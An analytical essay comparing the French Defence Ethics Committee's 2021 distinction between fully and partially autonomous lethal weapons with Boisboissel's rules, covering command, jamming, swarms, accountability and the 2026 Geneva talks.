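A SALIA (PALWS in English) is a lethal weapon that combines automation and software. A commander who has assessed the situation and takes responsibility can assign it tasks, limited in space and time and subject to conditions, in critical functions such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging. It must have technical safeguards or built-in characteristics that prevent failures and misuse and stop the command from giving up its duties to assess the situation and report.

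The committee accepts that a SALIA may carry learning software able to change its own rules, or another SALIA's, during a mission, so long as the chain of command prevails. Changing its rules therefore does not by itself make a weapon a SALA. The word "beyond" in the definition of a SALA means that a weapon becomes one if it can change its rules outside the framework.

An underwater mine that detects a warship and explodes is neither a SALA nor a SALIA. The committee calls it a simple mechanism, with one main sensor and one main reaction, and says the same of the proximity fuze on an air-to-air missile. Neither makes anything like a decision. This fits the definitions, but it means that a weapon as simple as a mine is exempt from the guarantees the committee demands for a SALIA, even if nobody controls it.

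### Four reasons for refusal

The committee says France should refuse to use, manufacture or export SALA, for four reasons. SALA would break the chain of command, because a weapon that rewrites its mission no longer carries out anyone's order. They would also contradict a French constitutional principle, the *nécessaire libre disposition de la force armée*, under which the armed forces must remain at the free disposal of the President and the government, who could not fully direct a force whose weapons chose their own aims.

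The committee's third reason is that nothing would assure compliance with humanitarian law. It gives the example of a soldier facing an armed person who has an adult's build and a child's features. What the soldier should do depends on the context, the rules of engagement and many subtle signals, and even soldiers do not always resolve such cases the same way. The example closely resembles Boisboissel's child with a toy gun. Finally, the committee argues that SALA would violate military ethics, which it sums up as honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity. It fears that leaving machines to open fire could cause an identity crisis in the forces or destroy their cohesion.

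The first two reasons follow almost directly from the definition, since a weapon able to leave its commander's framework is outside command. They are sound, but they rule out little that an army would want. The other two also apply to a SALIA, though the committee only partly recognises this. A SALIA that stays within its framework can still mistake a child for a soldier, and it too is a machine that opens fire. The committee's list of SALIA risks includes public and military unease about force without human intervention, and operators who trust the machine blindly or no longer feel able to take over. But it treats these as risks to manage, whereas it treats similar concerns about a SALA as reasons to refuse the weapon.

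Pêcheur warned, in remarks reported by SD Québec (2021), that states would field autonomous systems fairly soon and that terrorist groups would try to. Although the committee refuses SALA, it therefore wants French research to continue, partly to find ways of defeating such weapons without using them.

### Five guarantees for SALIA

The committee says France should consider designing or using a SALIA only if it can give five guarantees, the "5 Cs". Command means an unbroken chain of responsibility, down to the operation order that states who is responsible for opening fire. Risk control requires technical and operational validation before the weapon enters service, then systematic feedback from its use. Compliance requires lawyers to review the weapon throughout its life, and again when a new function could change their earlier finding. Competence covers training at every level of command.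 Confidence depends on formal qualification of the automated critical functions and on national control over their hardware and software.

The guidelines on use turn the first guarantee into rules an officer could apply. Under G6, the command sets a framework of use for every mission, covering the target, the limits in space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. A SALIA must never operate without this framework, and it must not be able to leave it unless the chain of command intervenes. Under G5, only that chain may cancel a mission or change its targets, and the command must evaluate the consequences of the weapon's lethal actions. The French original, the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), has *objectifs* where the English has "targets", so the rule also reserves the mission's wider aims to humans.

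If the framework no longer fits the situation, G7 requires the chain of command to validate a new one explicitly. The English wording applies this to urgent situations, while the French is firmer and requires it however urgent the situation is. Under G8, one SALIA may not give another a mission outside the original framework without prior approval, which matters most for swarms. Under G9, machine learning during a mission should be subject to clear conditions. G11 calls for a formal list of who is responsible at each stage, from the first specification of the weapon to its use. G17 calls for mechanisms that preserve human control, with emergency deactivation "if necessary".

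The committee requires limits but does not specify how tight they must be. An officer could authorise a weapon to attack any armoured vehicle in a province for a month and still comply with the wording of G6. Whether such an order would amount to command depends on how much the officer could know about that province a month ahead, and the guidelines contain no test for that.

The ministry at first responded cautiously, promising to study the opinion carefully and saying that Parly would comment once its departments had absorbed the conclusions, according to ActuIA, a French outlet on artificial intelligence. It condemned any wish to develop, use or export weapons able to change their rules for lethal force beyond the framework initially set. That statement adopts the committee's definition of a SALA almost word for word, but it does not commit the ministry to any of the twenty-five guidelines.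 The distinction has since come into general use, though somewhat less precisely. The École de guerre économique's *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*, a business-school report, presents it as France's position but defines SALA as weapons that select and engage targets without *sufficient* human intervention, a vaguer and probably much larger category.

### The two sets of rules side by side

In 2016 Boisboissel defended "LAWS" and wrote of using them "in a fully autonomous mode". French officials use "fully autonomous" only for weapons they reject, and the committee refuses LAWS absolutely. Yet the weapon he described is close to a SALIA. An officer sets its limits and switches the mode on, and its software does not rewrite its own rules. He also rejects the weapon the committee refuses, one that escapes its commander's control. Both he and the committee would let a machine kill without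 a human approving the shot, so they disagree much less with each other than with people who think each attack needs a human judgement.

The committee's opinion and Boisboissel's rules differ more in the detail. Boisboissel wants a specially trained officer, or a small group of them, to switch the weapon on. The committee writes only of "the command", and leaves it to decide the degree of control for each piece of equipment and context. The committee is more thorough about the responsibilities of designers, buyers and users, which it wants set out in writing before anything goes wrong. In 2016 Boisboissel wanted engineers to certify the machine but wrote mostly about the commander's liability.

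Both the committee and Boisboissel insist on limits in time and space. The committee adds that the weapon should be unable to leave its framework, a requirement that binds the engineers as well as the officer.

Boisboissel's rule on taking back control is stricter than the committee's, because it requires autonomous fire to stop whenever the link fails. The committee considers a device that inhibits the weapon very important, but only one solution among several. It also suggests constant communication, tracking the machine's position, a command to abort and return, orders confirmed by two different means, and self-destruction if the link is lost. The 2018 joint concept even allows a semi-autonomous system to cut communication deliberately for stealth and finish its mission. If the link breaks by accident, the system must keep strictly to the last framework it received, which may include an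 instruction to return or wait.

Boisboissel names the undersea world among the best settings for these weapons, but de Ganay and Gouttefarde point out that no one can maintain a communication link at great depth. A robot submarine that obeyed Boisboissel's strict rule could not fire there, a drawback he does not mention. The committee's looser approach would let it fire, but nobody could recall the weapon while it stayed down.

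Boisboissel relies on a black box for records. The committee makes reporting a basic duty of command and wants the qualification of critical functions to allow investigation after an incident, but it does not specifically ask for a black box. A black box's log is easier to specify and check, but the committee's demand is broader, because the log records when the officer activated the weapon but not whether anyone had documented the risk beforehand.

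The committee and Boisboissel differ most on learning. His 2016 rules banned self-learning software in targeting, while the committee would allow it if engineers characterise the training data and qualify the result. The committee prefers off-line learning, so that people keep control over the data and changes to the system, but G9 does not rule out learning during a mission. The committee gives good reasons for unease: the correlations that such software finds often mean nothing to a human, an enemy can poison the data, and a system that changes in service may behave in ways its users were not trained for. Boisboissel later moved from a ban to supervision, which brought him close to the committee's position.

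He also set stricter limits on when an army may use autonomous fire, allowing it only in a short list of situations and never in cities. The committee sees uses for SALIA on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and excludes no setting. It leaves the question of whether a machine may take over targeting and opening fire to a risk analysis based on ethical principles. It thinks acceptability varies with the case. For instance, stopping a possibly manned vehicle that has entered a forbidden zone could be legitimate if there were sufficient guarantees against collateral damage. A case-by-case analysis can take account of facts that a list misses, but a commander who badly wants the weapon can also skew it more easily.

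### Where Phalanx belongs

The Phalanx ship's gun, with which Boisboissel began his argument in 2016, is a good test of the definitions. The committee discusses it among the risks of SALIA, as a system that selects and destroys targets without human intervention within a limited framework, but never expressly calls it a SALIA.

Phalanx is better labelled a SALIA than an automaton, provided that a commander has assigned the task and the safeguards are in place. It is not a SALA, since it cannot rewrite its rules of engagement. Unlike a mine, it classifies what its radar detects and decides whether to engage, and these are the critical functions in the committee's definition. The committee also gives the self-protection of ships as an example of what SALIA offer. The deputies classed Phalanx as an automaton, like the sea mine, on the ground that it reacts systematically to a known threat and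 cannot adapt to a change in its surroundings. Boisboissel had reminded them that automata are predictable and do not adapt.

If Phalanx is classed as mere automation, the five guarantees do not cover the gun, even though it can shoot down an airliner. The committee imagines such a system destroying a non-hostile aircraft, and says investigators would have to ask who decided to use it in that environment, whether they knew about the possible error, and whether the designers had documented it. A navy could answer these questions after an accident only if it had treated the gun as a SALIA beforehand.

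### Leaving the framework

In paragraph 55 the committee complicates its scheme by conceding that it cannot rule out exceptional cases in which overriding the specifications would bring an operational advantage and be acceptable to the command. Suppose an officer sends armed drones to destroy a missile launcher inside a marked area, and the launcher drives two kilometres past the boundary. The officer would probably want the drones to follow. If the officer can reach them and approves a larger area, this is a new framework under G7, and the drones are still SALIA. If jamming has cut the link and the drones can extend the area themselves, they are SALA, even though they are doing what the officer would have wanted.

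The same drones could fall into either category, depending on one permission in their software. The committee concludes that the two categories must be separated not only by good human use but also by technical or organisational safeguards, such as physical devices, qualification, certification, or a design that prevents the weapon from exceeding its limits.

Design guideline G18 helps make this workable. It lets a commander freely modify the mission, but requires a regulated technical and operational process to change the weapon's field of employment. The officer could therefore extend the drones' search area by radio, but could not decide during a battle that drones approved for use against vehicles should now target people.

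The committee describes the difference between SALA and SALIA as one of nature, but if an organisational safeguard can separate the two, the difference is partly one of procedure. Two armies could own identical drones, and only the one that locked the permission and enforced the lock would have a SALIA. An army would be most tempted to open the lock in the cases that paragraph 55 describes, when doing so would win the engagement.

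### Did Boisboissel influence the committee?

No available source shows that Boisboissel influenced the committee's opinion, despite its similarities to his rules. The committee credited the military profession and defence think tanks with "highly relevant contributions", but did not name the contributors or the experts it met. The Ministère des Armées' *Liste des membres du comité d'éthique de la défense* gives a short biography of each member, and none mentions a post at CREC.

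Two committee members had contact with the centre's work. Catherine Tessier, an engineer at the aerospace research centre ONERA, wrote on robot autonomy in *Drones et killer robots*, the 2015 volume that Boisboissel co-edited. She also shared some of his doubts about the call for a ban. *On the Autonomy and Threat of 'Killer Robots'* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) sets out reservations about the 2015 open letter. The other member, Jeangène Vilmer, cited the 2015 volume alongside his own *Terminator Ethics* in *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016).

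Boisboissel's ideas could have reached the committee more directly through the parliamentary report. De Ganay and Gouttefarde heard Berthier by video link, received a written contribution from Boisboissel and quoted him several times, and the committee cited their report. But the committee mainly took Jeangène Vilmer's definition from it, which it presented alongside the others before writing its own. The elements the committee shares with Boisboissel, such as subordination, limits in space and time and a means of halting the mission, were already in the joint concept of 2018. His six conditions are two years older than that concept, but nothing shows that its drafters had read them.

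## Whether command can be kept in practice, 2022–2026

The committee's opinion and Boisboissel's rules both assume that an officer can set a weapon's limits, follow what it does and usually stop it. Since 2022, researchers and soldiers have found reasons to doubt this, especially when the officer has many machines to control, little time or no radio link. Some have also asked whether France gives up anything by refusing SALA.

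### What France gives up

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons differently. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) stays close to Heyns's 2013 definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. The weapon's sensors trigger an attack when they detect something that fits a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon need not use AI or be able to change its own rules. The ICRC's examples include mines, some loitering munitions (flying weapons that wait over an area for a target), ships' close-in guns and systems that protect vehicles from incoming projectiles.

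Any SALIA that chooses and engages targets within its framework is autonomous in this sense. Mines, which the French committee set aside as simple mechanisms, are also autonomous in this sense. The ICRC observes that armies have used mines with far less restraint than other autonomous weapons, and that the humanitarian consequences led states to adopt special rules against them.

In *Deus ex machina*, a 2022 study for the French research institute Ifri, Laure de Rochegonde argued that SALA serve France as a foil, because refusing them lets it get round the ethical objections and still join the technological race. She thought it unlikely that anyone would build a SALA before 2040. She wrote the study for a research programme that the French military staffs oversee, and she wanted France to become the best "fast follower" of the United States, China and Russia.

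But she also described armies that might want such weapons, including one that was outnumbered or cornered, or one that wanted to deny ground to an enemy, as with a minefield. France could one day be the outnumbered side, so its refusal of these weapons is a real commitment. The refusal is only a small disadvantage now, but it might become a serious one in a losing war.

The stronger reply to the ICRC is that existing limits have mostly worked. The ICRC itself says that armies generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under an operator who can intervene. Boisboissel set similar conditions in 2016. The ICRC fears that swarms, mobile loitering munitions and a wider range of targets will weaken these limits, and it wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest.

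In a 2022 working paper for the UN expert group, France and six other European states proposed a plan with a similar structure but a higher threshold for prohibition. Damien Cottier described the plan in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. States would recognise as unlawful any weapon that operates "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", and would regulate other weapons with autonomous features. This is roughly the French distinction in diplomatic language.

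Cottier backed the plan, but his summary would prohibit weapons that kill without "any meaningful human control", which is a broader category. A weapon that an officer authorises to attack any armoured vehicle in a province for a month, as the wording of G6 permits, is not completely outside human control, but it is much more doubtful that anyone has meaningful control over it. Most of the disagreement about SALIA concerns weapons like this.

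### Many machines at once

The unplanned collective behaviour that Lambert warned of in his 2022 paper for CREC creates a dilemma for any country that might face large numbers of autonomous weapons. The country may be unable to defend itself if it renounces such systems, but it may lose control of them if it uses them. Lambert wanted diplomacy first, and then defensive systems whose freedom stays within bounds that reflect military and political intentions. He calls this the permanent preservation of meaning, which requires a machine's actions to keep serving the purpose for which someone deployed it. He rejected both copying a ruthless enemy and ignoring the threat.

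Limits on each machine are not enough to secure this. Suppose a commander allows a group of interceptors to shoot down any drone that comes within five kilometres. Each launch gives away a position and draws two more enemy drones, and the group sends one interceptor at each. Launches double every round, so if a round takes five seconds, the group is launching 64 interceptors at a time after half a minute. Every interceptor has kept to its permitted target, area and time, but a commander who wanted to stay hidden until dawn is now in a battle.

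The framework of use could limit the group as a whole, say to ten launches a minute unless an officer approves more. The committee's guideline G6 allows such a cap, since under it the command sets constraints for every mission. But in a real saturation attack the group would reach the cap within seconds, and saturation is Boisboissel's main reason for letting a machine fire without approval. The commander would have to decide beforehand whether keeping the cap was more dangerous than going without it, and that would depend on enemy machines that nobody had been able to test.

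CREC took up the problem at a study day in Paris on 28 September 2023, which Boisboissel organised with Bruno Ricaud of the arms manufacturer Nexter. The programme, CReC Saint-Cyr's *Intelligence Artificielle et commandement militaire* (2023), starts from the fact that a leader cannot steer every robot in a swarm. The leader would leave that task to the swarm's collective software and direct only the swarm as a whole. The organisers asked how anyone could assess a situation when a unit's survival depends on a few thousandths of a second, and how a leader could control machines whose behaviour might, at least for the moment, exceed human control.

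The organisers also feared that if machines pass information directly to one another, the levels of command on which subsidiarity depends could gradually disappear and officers could become specialised operators.

In 2016 Boisboissel pictured an officer who switches a weapon on, watches it and can switch it off. The questions of 2023 imply that in the fastest engagements, watching may be of no use until the engagement is over. The programme lists talks on why and how to keep a human in the decision loop but contains no conclusions, so it does not show whether Boisboissel changed his rules in response. It also describes SALIA more loosely than the committee's formal definition, as systems to which the command agrees to delegate some decision calculations within a general framework set by humans. This description omits the committee's strict limits in space and time.

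### Who answers for the result

In *Le chef militaire et l’automatisation du combat*, the retired general Patrick Alabergère repeats that looser description of SALIA and doubts that the French position will hold. He expects that once a system can identify and strike a target within seconds, humans will only supervise, without taking part in each action. He points out that France refused to arm its drones when it first acquired them, but soon armed them. According to Alabergère, the manufacturer Thales can already fly a swarm of about ten different drones under one operator.

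He also expects responsibility to be diluted among the engineer who designed the algorithm, the politician who ordered the weapon, the officers who ordered its use and the operator who activated the autonomous mode. Since investigators would struggle to work out each person's share, he thinks the military leader would probably take all the blame.

This would leave one person answering for something that many people controlled. Boisboissel's separate duties for designers, leaders and operators would help, as would the committee's written list of who is responsible at each stage, because investigators could ask whether each person had done their part. But a list does not help a commander understand the weapon. Cottier noted doubts that military leaders can understand complex programming well enough to have the knowledge criminal liability normally requires. He added that a commander who knowingly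 activates a weapon with unforeseeable effects may still be liable for recklessness.

Cottier's report also contains a point in Boisboissel's favour. After British soldiers shot suspected IRA members in Gibraltar, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life in the control and organisation of the operation, not in the soldiers' own actions. A court can therefore judge decisions made well before anyone fired, as Boisboissel's account requires. But the judgment was against the state, and it doesn't follow that an individual officer would be guilty of a crime.

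The European plan of 2022 would require commanders and operators to understand a weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards. An army could test this in exercises. Before activating the weapon, the officer would write down what it was likely to attack and what it would leave alone, and examiners would compare these predictions with what happened. An officer whose predictions were often wrong would not really be in command, even with all the required paperwork signed.

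### When the radio link fails

Boisboissel's 2016 rule stops autonomous fire when the link fails, so an enemy can stop the weapon from firing autonomously by jamming the link. De Rochegonde wrote that the fighting in Ukraine in 2014 had already shown how vulnerable drones were to jamming. She considered a weapon's ability to continue its mission after losing contact with its operator an advantage of autonomy. An army that wants autonomy for this reason cannot also accept Boisboissel's rule.

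How much the rule hampers a weapon depends on where the officer is. A warship's officer and gun are on the same ship and can communicate by cable, so radio jamming need not stop the gun from firing. The same is true of a system that protects a vehicle with its crew inside. Boisboissel's argument from speed is also strongest in these cases. The rule would hamper his escort of unmanned combat aircraft much more. If the enemy jammed the pilot's link to the escorts, they would stop firing and leave the pilot unprotected.

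In *Ethique et systèmes d’armes autonomes*, Jean-François Pelliard, who directs an observatory on the future of the navy, offers a more flexible test. He names three means of control: strict limits on the mission, justified trust in the machine, and a human veto. He thinks a commander needs at least two of them. A veto requires a link good enough to show the operator what the drone is doing and what is around it, so jamming can remove the veto. A drone normally steered by remote control may then carry on alone only if the limits and trust both hold.

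However, trust earned in one place may not carry over to another. Pelliard gives the example of a camera system trained to recognise threats around the harbour of Toulon, with its hills, warships and yachts, which would not suit Abu Dhabi, where the desert is close and there are many traditional boats. A drone that lost its link in unfamiliar waters would have only its limits left, and Pelliard considers those insufficient on their own.

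Some uses of autonomy against jamming leave the choice of target to a person. Suppose an operator picks out a tank on a screen, the drone locks on, and jamming cuts the link two seconds before impact. The drone continues towards the target the operator chose, and the ICRC does not count this kind of lock-on as making a weapon autonomous. If the drone loses contact earlier and searches the area for any tank, its software selects the target. Boisboissel's rule is aimed at this second case. An army could allow the first and still keep some protection against jamming, though nobody could turn the drone away if a civilian car drew up beside the tank.

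The French F21 torpedo is close to the first case. According to Pelliard, a human decides to fire, and AI then helps the torpedo find its assigned target and avoid countermeasures. He still asks whether it could strike the wrong target.

In diplomacy, France has accepted a weaker rule than Boisboissel's. The European plan of 2022 requires communication links and a means of deactivating the weapon "unless technically not feasible". The exception makes sense under water, where no link may be possible. But a government could also use it to exempt a drone whose signal the enemy had jammed, when the requirement is most needed.

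It is hard to tell how far armies have already gone. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that some armed drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in conflict zones but were not widely used. This is weak evidence about any particular weapon, and it does not show whether the drones kept searching for targets after losing their communications links.

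### The committee's later opinion on AI

The Defence Ethics Committee returned to the subject in *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, an opinion written after June 2024 that covers military AI in general, from translation to targeting. The committee presents it as a sequel to the 2021 opinion and withdraws nothing, but no longer uses the terms SALA and SALIA.

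It keeps the main principles. Human responsibility allows no exceptions, and the ministry should define the duties of everyone involved, including the people who label training data. The use of AI must remain subject to the command's assessment of the situation. Subordinates may make decisions at their own level but must report them to a higher authority.

The committee now puts more emphasis on flexibility, recommending that commanders, and those to whom they delegate, be able to vary the level of automation with the circumstances. It says armies must be able to automate tasks to keep up their speed and numbers under saturating attacks or in high-intensity combat. It also warns that too much human control could restrict a system so much that it loses its benefit. Boisboissel gave largely the same reasons in 2016. The committee does not say whether the automated tasks include opening fire,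 but it seems not to exclude this, since it asks for thorough legal review of AI used for that purpose.

It also defends an officer's right to doubt the software and overrule it based on experience or intuition. When there is time, the officer should check before acting, as the lieutenant in Boisboissel's story did when he sent his sergeant back to the crossroads. But the committee also wants decision aids to offer reliable "reflex solutions" when the decision-maker is mentally overloaded, which is when officers are least able to doubt what they see on the screen.

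Command may therefore weaken even if a human fires every shot. The committee describes DeMAIA, a system that the ministry's AI agency showed at the Eurosatory arms fair in 2024. It analyses pictures from six cameras on a Griffon armoured vehicle and draws a red rectangle around any equipment or person it detects, up to three kilometres away. The crew still decides what to do, but it may pay less attention to whatever has no rectangle. DeMAIA is neither a SALA nor a SALIA, and the ICRC also leaves decision aids outside its definition of autonomous weapons. The committee recommends training soldiers to notice when the software is failing and to keep the skills to fight without it.

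### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The 128 states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, as Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026) explained beforehand. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to begin that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. France was not among these countries, although it had supported the two-part plan of 2022.

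ABC News reported that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any state can block them. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the 2015 open letter, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue for a fourteenth year.

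Boisboissel called a ban delusional in 2016, expecting it to fail because anyone could adapt civilian technology. The failure in Geneva gives his view some support, but it had a different cause. A few military powers did not want binding rules, although activists said that most countries supported work towards a treaty, so the states never reached the problem of civilian technology.

Cottier warned in 2023 that the consensus rule might block the talks, and suggested that the Council of Europe could then begin work on its own agreement, open to other states. France could use such an agreement to make its refusal of SALA legally binding without waiting for Russia. The agreement would probably not bind the adversaries Alabergère has in mind, who do not share French ethical rules.
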